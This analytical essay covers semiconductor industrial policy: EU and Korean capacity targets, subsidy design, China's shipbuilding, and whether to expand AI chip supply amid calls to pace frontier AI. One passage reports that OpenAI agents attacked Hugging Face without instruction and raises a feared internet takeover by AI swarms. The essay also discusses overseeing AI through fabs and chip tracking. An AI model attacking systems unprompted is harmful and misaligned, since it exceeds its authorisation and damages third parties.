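The European Union aims to account for at least 20% of world production "in value" of cutting-edge and sustainable chips by 2030, according to the Council of the European Union. Planners can't work out how many wafers that requires from the percentage alone, because it also depends on how much the rest of the world makes. The Commission cites a forecast that world chip sales will reach $1.6 trillion in 2030. If the target covered all chips, 20% would have been about $140 billion in 2025 and would be $320 billion in 2030.

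In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had compared its 20% target with the wrong baseline. The Commission had presented 20% as double Europe's existing share of 10%, but that 10% was European companies' share of revenue across the whole value chain, while the target was for advanced chips made in Europe. In 2020 only plants in Taiwan and South Korea made 5 nm chips, so Europe's share of those was zero.

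The auditors calculated that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity by 2030. ASML had estimated that a 20% share would require $264 billion of investment and that keeping 8% would require $66 billion. The first Chips Act was meant to bring in at least €86 billion (about $90 billion), of which the Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion. Two of the 13 first-of-a-kind plants that the auditors identified would have made chips below 5 nm, but the chipmaker had put both on hold.

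Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025) reports that the EU's share was 9.8% in 2022 and that forecasters expected 11.7% in 2030. In June 2026 the European Commission still put it below 10%, although public and private investors had committed more than €52 billion to production plants. Measured against the target, the programme therefore looks like a failure even though it is building capacity.

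The 20% target may also have been aimed at the wrong chips. In a 2022 survey of 43 companies cited by the European Court of Auditors, most expected demand was for 65–90 nm chips, and the shortages that stopped car factories did not involve cutting-edge chips. AI data centres have since made advanced chips more important to Europe. None of the national plans that the auditors examined stated how much the country would contribute to the target, so no government was responsible for reaching it.

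### South Korea's doubling

South Korea's government wants to double the country's DRAM production within five years, which requires growth of about 15% a year. The number of fabs this takes depends on how officials measure production. If they count gigabytes, newer processes that fit more memory on each wafer will provide part of the increase. But a shift towards high-bandwidth memory, which needs more wafers per gigabyte, would increase the number of fabs needed.

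The world would also have to buy all this memory. According to Hunt, South Korea had about half of the world's DRAM capacity in 2021. If that is still true and nobody else expands, doubling Korean output would raise the world's by half, and demand would need to grow by about 8% a year for five years to absorb it. If Micron and the Chinese memory makers doubled their output too, demand would need to grow by 15% a year. That may well happen during an AI boom, but the fabs will still be running afterwards. According to Financial Express, some of the extra plants near Seoul are due for completion only in the mid-2030s, well after the five years end.

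Lee Jong-ho, a professor of electrical engineering at Seoul National University, thinks the government is moving too fast. He said nobody could know whether demand would stay strong for 20 or 30 years, and that "the consequences would be severe" if it fell. Samsung's shares lost nearly 5% on the day of the announcement and SK hynix's lost 1.7%. One day's trading is weak evidence, but some analysts said they feared excess supply.

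President Lee Jae Myung says South Korea must secure "overwhelming production capacity in advance". By the capacity rule, that is too much unless the extra plants bring very large benefits to others. It could have a strategic purpose, since rivals may not build if they see that Samsung and SK hynix already have. But the memory industry's past busts suggest that rivals often build anyway. If they did, the two companies would bear most of the loss, and the state would be left with the power lines and water pipes built for the plants.

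### Surplus, standby and stockpiles

Surplus capacity is capacity that its owner can't use at prices that cover its running costs and a return on its construction cost. Building it was a mistake, at least in hindsight. Standby capacity is idle on purpose, and someone pays the owner to keep it ready for an emergency. A stockpile holds chips or materials that factories have already made.

Ford's *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* recommends domestic fabs, stockpiles and larger inventories as separate forms of insurance against events such as a blockade of Taiwan. He thinks companies should mostly deal with ordinary shortages and surpluses themselves, since both are normal in this industry.

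Standby capacity is expensive at the leading edge. Keeping a tenth of a $25 billion fab idle costs about $500 million a year in depreciation, not counting staff. The idle line may also fail when the country needs it, because engineers can't practice improving yield without making wafers.

A government can instead let ordinary customers use the line and reserve the right to have its own orders filled first in an emergency. From 2028 the Commission will be able to impose such priority orders on certain European plants during a crisis. This approach avoids paying for idle machines but produces no extra wafers, so another customer has to wait. The European Court of Auditors also notes that a plant may need time to requalify its lines, even when the new chip looks similar to the old one.

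Stockpiles are useful in the first months of a crisis, while new wafers are still moving through the fab. They work best for products that stay useful for years, such as the microcontrollers in cars. AI accelerators lose value too fast to stockpile. A government that fills its warehouses during a slump gives fabs orders when they most need them and avoids worsening a shortage. Ford writes that Huawei and other Chinese firms made the 2021 shortage worse by stockpiling chips ahead of expected American sanctions.

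### Is China's mature-chip capacity a surplus?

The US Trade Representative defines structural excess capacity as underused capacity that government policies keep in place. Kilcrease and Gertz (2026), in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, point out that Chinese makers of mature chips may not fit this definition, because they use about as large a share of their capacity as other companies do. Yet China's capacity has roughly doubled since 2015, and it accounts for more than half of the expansion planned worldwide. Much of the new output may be for Chinese buyers, who are among the world's largest users of these chips.

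But utilisation is a poor test of a surplus. If the state has paid for a fab, its owner can keep it full by selling at any price above the running costs. The idle machines may then be in foreign fabs that lost the orders. Officials would need to know whether the Chinese fabs earn enough to cover their construction costs, and outsiders can't easily find that out because much of the state's support comes through share purchases and cheap loans.

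Kilcrease and Gertz think the growing Chinese share is a strategic problem for the United States whether or not it counts as a surplus. They also argue that American tariffs alone mostly push Chinese chips into other markets. The tariff argument is convincing for goods with a world price, because producers who lose sales in those markets will try to sell more in the United States. The Trade Representative's complaint about South Korea's planned fabs is weaker than its complaint about China under its own definition, which requires existing capacity to be underused.

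### What happened to China's shipyards

What a subsidised expansion can cost is clearer in shipbuilding. In the 2000s China set out to become the world's largest shipbuilder. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied the result using data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014. China didn't publish its subsidies, so they inferred them from how much shipyards' costs appeared to fall once the policy began. They then simulated how the world industry would have developed without the support.

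They estimate that the subsidies came to $91 billion. More than two-thirds helped new shipyards enter the business, for example through cheap land. The policy raised investment by 140% and China's world market share by over 40%, but 70% of the expansion was business taken from Japan and South Korea. Over the shipyards' lifetimes, each dollar of subsidy added only 18 cents to their profits. Many of the new yards were small and inefficient, and many stood idle when ship prices collapsed after the financial crisis.

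The government had set output goals for 2010 and 2015, and the industry met both several years early. Officials who looked only at those goals would have called the policy a great success.

Subsidies for production and investment went mostly to large, efficient yards. They raised the industry's revenue by more than they cost, unlike subsidies for new entrants. Barwick and colleagues also calculate that support given during slumps would have been nearly twice as effective at raising long-term profits as support given during booms, when expanding is more expensive. The American tax credit's December 2026 deadline instead encourages chipmakers to start building during a boom, while ASML is sold out.

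Profits also leave out some of the benefits. The extra ships lowered freight rates by about 6% and increased China's trade, and they may have helped its navy. Chipmakers learn from each other's production, but Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards did. Shipbuilding also has many producers, so subsidies could not win much market power. The study is therefore a better guide to mature chips, where Chinese cities and provinces have backed many new firms, than to leading-edge logic.

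### When several governments subsidise at once

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur recount in *Industrial Policy* that Europe, Japan, South Korea and China have all run national shipbuilding programmes in the past century. Governments are running their chip programmes at the same time as one another.

In the wafer example, firms build 140,000 and the best total is 150,000. If one government pays for the missing 10,000, everyone's average gain rises from 7.44 to 7.50 million. If two governments each fill the same gap, capacity reaches 160,000 and the gain falls back to 7.44 million. With three, it falls to 7.26 million, which is less than if none of them had acted. Capacity overshoots even though each government's forecast was right, because none of them counted the others' plants.

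Governments' published goals can't all be met. The European Court of Auditors lists a target of 80% of advanced chips for Taiwan by 2033 and an American claim to be on track for 30% of world production by 2032. Europe's 20% brings the total to 130%, before counting South Korea, Japan or China. The three figures measure slightly different things, but the problem is the same one C.C. Wei has with his customers' forecasts.

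Governments could reduce the overshoot by telling each other what they plan to subsidise. Kilcrease and Gertz propose this for mature chips, as part of a "chips club" of friendly countries that would also favour each other's chips in public purchasing. Hunt suggested a division of labour, with the United States concentrating on leading-edge logic while allies such as Germany and Japan built older kinds. Both ideas are difficult because a government gains when a plant moves to its country, even if the world doesn't. The EU hasn't solved this among its own members, since the Commission has no mandate to coordinate national spending on chips. A government that wants a domestic plant for security may also accept some surplus to get it.

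### Sharing the loss, or making it smaller

The $20 billion plant loses $14 billion if demand is low. The table compares ways of dealing with that loss, assuming that the foundry learns what demand will be before it commits the rest of the money and that the delay costs it nothing.

| Design | Foundry, high demand | Foundry, low demand | Public cost, low demand | Break-even chance of high demand |
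|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything at once | +$12bn | −$14bn | 0 | 54% |
| Build half, and the rest if demand is high | +$12bn | −$7bn | 0 | 37% |
| Build a $5bn shell, and buy tools if demand is high | +$12bn | −$5bn | 0 | 29% |
| $6bn grant, returned if demand is high | +$12bn | −$8bn | $6bn | 40% |
| $6bn standby fee if demand is low | +$12bn | −$8bn | $6bn | 40% |

Building in stages and starting with an empty shell reduce the loss, whereas the grant and the fee only move part of it to taxpayers. On these figures, a foundry that sees a 40% chance of high demand would build the shell without any public money, though it would just break even with the grant.

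The assumptions make both methods look better than they are. A half-sized fab costs more per wafer, and its second half may open after customers have gone elsewhere. A shell can't make chips until it is equipped, and ASML's advanced machines take more than a year to arrive, so the foundry may have to order them before it knows what demand will be. A government could help by paying for the shell, as with the ready site in the previous section, and would lose at most $5 billion.

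Profit sharing lets taxpayers recover money from successful plants to cover their losses on others. Since 2021, the EU has required a version of this in one of its main state-aid schemes, through a clause that recovers aid if profits are high enough. Profit sharing works well if some plants succeed while others fail, but it works badly for AI chip plants because one slump could leave none of them with profits to share.

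Repayment clauses usually apply when a company breaks a commitment. Under the CHIPS Act, for example, the government can take back a grant if the company significantly expands advanced chipmaking in China. Clauses that also require repayment when a plant closes can make a surplus worse. Suppose a foundry would have to return a $3.6 billion grant if it shut a plant, but would lose $1 billion by running the plant through a slump. The foundry will keep the plant running, and the unwanted chips will push prices down for other chipmakers.

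In a slump, a standby fee costs taxpayers the same as the returnable grant, but it also buys them emergency capacity. The contract has to specify which chips the plant must be able to make and how quickly, and officials need to test this periodically by running real wafers. Otherwise a foundry could collect the fee for a line that nobody wants and that no longer works.

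## Whether governments should enlarge the supply of AI chips

Standby fees and returnable grants deal with plants whose chips nobody wants. In 2026, some of the companies that buy the most AI chips began to worry about the opposite case, in which demand stays strong and AI develops faster than anyone can control.

### Three aims behind one policy

A government that wants to secure AI chips may want more computing power for the world, a larger share for itself and its allies, or the same output from safer places. Suppose the world makes 10 million accelerators a year, buyers in one alliance get 7 million of them, and plants outside Taiwan make 1 million.

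| Policy | World output | Alliance's share | Made outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 70% | 10% |
| A new plant in Taiwan adds 2 million, sold in the same proportions | 12 million | 70% | 8% |
| The alliance stops exporting 1 million to a rival and uses them itself | 10 million | 80% | 10% |
| A foundry moves production of 2 million from Taiwan to Arizona | 10 million | 70% | 30% |
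| A new plant in Arizona adds 2 million, all for the alliance | 12 million | 75% | 25% |

A new Arizona plant changes all three figures, so people who disagree about AI can support it for different reasons. Someone who fears a blockade of Taiwan but thinks AI is advancing too fast could support moving production but oppose adding to it. Officials will find it hard to do one without the other, because TSMC is expanding in both Taiwan and Arizona and nobody can observe what it would have built without the subsidy.

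### The case for more computing power

Computing hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages. But the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to the think tank CNAS. CNAS also cites an index of rental prices for the newer B200, which rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to more than $5.04 in mid-March. AI companies are rationing their computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March, and Sam Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI was holding back new features because it lacked computing power.

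Large AI companies can pay high prices for chips, but university researchers and small firms may have to give up projects. A larger supply would help them without requiring officials to decide who deserves access.

Supporters also expect large economic gains. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI had twice the computing power, their revenue would quadruple. Huang has an interest in this claim because NVIDIA sells the chips, but Anthropic's annualised revenue did rise from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Another argument is medical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, a shortage of chips could delay them, and people could die as a result.

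The argument from national advantage depends more on each country's share of AI chips than on the total supply. If the United States and China both doubled their stock of chips, the ratio between them would stay the same. In written testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and computing power as the resources that decide who leads in AI, and judged that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic urged the American government to keep control of how AI chips are distributed around the world, which would give the government more influence over each country's share.

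### What the letter and the essay ask for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter, which is only a few sentences long. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI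 development. They want governments to be able to slow AI down, but don't ask for a slowdown now. The letter doesn't mention chips or fabs.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

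His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei stresses that companies would keep training models, and none of the three steps mentions fabs. The essay's chip measures reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* aim to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad. They affect China's share of chips but don't address how many fabs its rivals should build. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes laws that would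 include speed limits on AI's self-improvement, and calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Would more chips make AI develop faster?

Neither text argues against building fabs, but their reasoning can support not building them. AI agents that do research need chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them. At a 40% chance of high demand, the $20 billion plant was only just worth building for society, so a fairly small harm from faster AI would make it not worth building. Nobody can measure that harm to within even $10 billion.

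The case for enlarging the chip supply depends a lot on whether limits on AI companies work. If a law capped how fast companies could improve their models, the companies would use many of the extra chips to serve customers, and prices could fall without speeding up the most dangerous research. If companies ignored the limits, or governments never passed any, a shortage of chips would be one of the few things still slowing AI development. TSMC's caution about expanding capacity already slows AI, as Ben Thompson complains, though it also leaves fewer chips for safety research.

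Support for some kind of limit grew quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, a leading advocate of speed, said companies may have to slow down to give society time to prepare. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

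Trump's objection assumes that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes this, arguing that the effect would be so small that even its direction is uncertain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects instead that established companies can afford to comply with rules that would crush new ones. A long chip shortage also favours established companies, because they have booked capacity years ahead. Anyone who opposes pacing because it favours established companies should also oppose using a shortage as a substitute.

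### Deciding now about the AI of 2029

A fab approved at the end of 2026 would probably start producing chips around 2029. Amodei's most specific fear is about 2027, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Refusing to fund a new fab would do almost nothing to slow AI in that period, because the chips used then will come from plants that companies have already built or started.

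Nobody can predict what conditions will be like when the fab opens. AI companies may by then have shown that they can control their systems, in which case a chip shortage would hold back useful work. Governments might instead have imposed strict limits on AI after a disaster. Officials could prepare for either outcome by paying at first only for a site and an empty building, because once the tools are installed, only a legal limit or very low chip prices would stop the plant from producing chips.

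Talk of pacing also increases the foundry's demand risk. Suppose the foundry expects a 60% chance of high demand if governments don't limit AI, but sees a 20% chance that they will impose limits that ruin demand. The overall chance of high demand falls to 48%, below the 54% the foundry needs, so it no longer builds.

A government that protects foundries against a fall in demand may find it harder to limit AI later. If it has made purchase commitments to several plants, strict limits on AI could oblige it to pay on all of them at once. The contracts could exclude falls in demand caused by the government's own rules, but foundries would then still carry a risk that the government controls.

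### Fabs as a place to monitor AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, contains the best-known version of the argument for overseeing AI through its chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects. Inspectors can find a large data centre and count its chips, a government can stop a particular user from buying more, and very few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

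Later work by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, is more specific about fabs. It lists ways to control chip production and rates how ready each is. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They see no technical obstacle to detecting new fabs or to checking that a fab has shut down, which satellite images and electricity use can reveal. They say that inspecting a working fab to limit how many chips it makes, or which designs, would take significant development. They give their lowest rating, for methods that lack even a functional prototype, to checking that new chips contain working hardware to enforce rules on their use.

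Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. Rival countries could verify it fairly easily because they would only have to confirm that each other's plants were making no new cutting-edge chips. A moratorium would achieve more the earlier it started, since the paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030. Barnett and colleagues suggest it could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research into better algorithms. That seems too optimistic, since they also warn that unmonitored chips would become dangerous if algorithms keep improving.

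If governments shut leading-edge fabs, they would disrupt the production of phones and other products as well as AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips use a small share of the world's advanced logic output but nearly all of its advanced packaging. Inspectors could therefore track most AI chips by monitoring packaging plants, without interfering with other products. However, a packaging plant costs less than a fab, so a country might find it easier to build one in secret.

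Export controls offer some evidence of how much power governments gain from concentrated chip production. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* says SMIC has been stuck at 7 nm for years without EUV machines. It also quotes Liang, an AI company founder, as saying that restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. However, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby has argued that the American controls on AI chips have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). These accounts could all be true if the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking but didn't keep Chinese AI companies as far behind as supporters of the controls wanted.

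### Whether subsidies weaken that control

Public money can weaken oversight by creating more producers that have to cooperate. Suppose an agreement to limit AI chips survives only if every producing country stays in it, and each has a 90% chance of staying. The agreement then has a 73% chance of surviving with three countries and a 53% chance with six. This assumes that countries decide independently, although one departure would probably encourage others.

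Depending on what it builds, government funding can add new countries or new companies to advanced chipmaking. TSMC's Arizona plants add a country but no new company, while Rapidus in Japan adds both. All of these plants still need EUV machines from ASML, which knows where it has delivered them, so subsidies for new fabs leave this bottleneck in place. China would weaken it far more if it developed its own EUV machine.

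A government also has legal power over a plant at home that it lacks over one abroad. American officials can require an inspection of a plant in Arizona but would need Taiwan's consent to inspect one in Hsinchu. This helps the country that pays for the plant but makes a worldwide agreement harder to reach.

Governments could also attach conditions to the money. A foundry might have to report how many AI chips it made and for whom, admit inspectors, or refuse orders from unapproved buyers. The CHIPS Act's clause on expansion in China is a precedent for security conditions, but it restricts where a company builds, not who uses its chips.

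Such conditions would have limited reach. If they covered only one subsidised fab, the foundry could fill sensitive orders at another. CHIPS Act awards typically covered only a small part of a project's cost, and a company as rich as TSMC could refuse the money if the conditions drove customers away. A law that applied to every plant in the country would be harder to avoid and wouldn't require a subsidy, though a government might use grants to test the reporting rules first. Oversight is therefore a weak reason to fund a fab, but a government funding one anyway would lose little by asking for production records.

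### Making better use of scarce chips

Governments can also change who gets the existing output. In May 2026, CNAS recommended several ways to do this, most of which could take effect years before a new fab opens.

The first is more money for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power. Congress approved $30 million for it through fiscal 2026, when large technology companies were expected to invest about $690 billion. At the March price, $30 million would rent about 680 B200 chips for a year. With supply fixed, researchers can get more chips only if other buyers get fewer, but those buyers would lose little, because even a hundred times as much money would be less than half a per cent of the companies' spending. People who want slower AI also have little reason to object, because some of these researchers study safety and none would have resources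 close to a big company's.

CNAS also wants to keep AI chips from China, arguing that each one sold there is one fewer for the United States and its allies. When uncertainty over regulation stalled sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, NVIDIA moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC to Rubin chips, for which it had orders from American firms. An American rule allows H200 exports only if the seller certifies that the exports won't take capacity from the domestic market, and CNAS doubts that anyone could honestly certify this.

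H200 and Rubin production don't trade off exactly one for one. The H200 uses an older TSMC process, so cancelling one doesn't immediately free a wafer for a Rubin, although both chips need scarce memory and packaging. Over several years, Chinese orders might also lead chipmakers to build more capacity, but that matters less while TSMC is turning customers away.

Thompson objects for a different reason, warning in Stratechery that if only the United States had militarily decisive AI, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but Thompson would let China buy NVIDIA's chips and let Huawei order from TSMC, so that China would also suffer if TSMC were destroyed. Both would keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese fabs. Thompson's argument will weaken if more production moves out of Taiwan, because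 an attack there would then do less damage to American AI.

CNAS wants the United States to export AI chips aggressively to allies, mostly for data centres that American companies build there. It fears that Chinese suppliers will otherwise win those markets, as Huawei did with 5G mobile networks. But chips spread across more countries are harder to track, which makes the recommendations on smuggling more important.

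CNAS supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking built into the hardware their lowest readiness rating, so a strict deadline could block legal exports until the technology works. Officials can begin with shipping records and data centre visits, which Barnett and colleagues consider ready to use.

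CNAS suggests that suppliers sell high-bandwidth memory only to approved chip designers. So few companies buy it separately that officials could realistically check them all. However, a start-up with a new accelerator would need approval before it could build a product. The US government would also want South Korea's cooperation, because two of the three suppliers are South Korean.

### Pax Silica

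Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025, is meant to help friendly countries coordinate the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. CNAS hopes it will keep governments from all subsidising the same visible bottlenecks while neglecting inputs further up the chain. Nittobo's glass cloth is a good candidate for subsidy, because expanding its production costs little compared with building a fab, and every ally whose chips need the cloth would benefit.

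CNAS wants each country to build on its existing strengths, but this conflicts with its other aim of a supply chain with no single point of failure. The Netherlands is strongest in EUV machines and Japan in insulating film, so if both specialise further, the allies will depend even more on ASML and Ajinomoto. Creating a second source would mean paying another country to do the same job less well, and the allies would have to agree on who pays.

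Coordination also requires the United States to decide whether it wants its allies to expand chip production. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative cited South Korea's planned memory fabs as a reason for new duties, even though American AI companies were short of memory. South Korea can hardly plan its share of an allied supply chain if building that share may lead to US duties.
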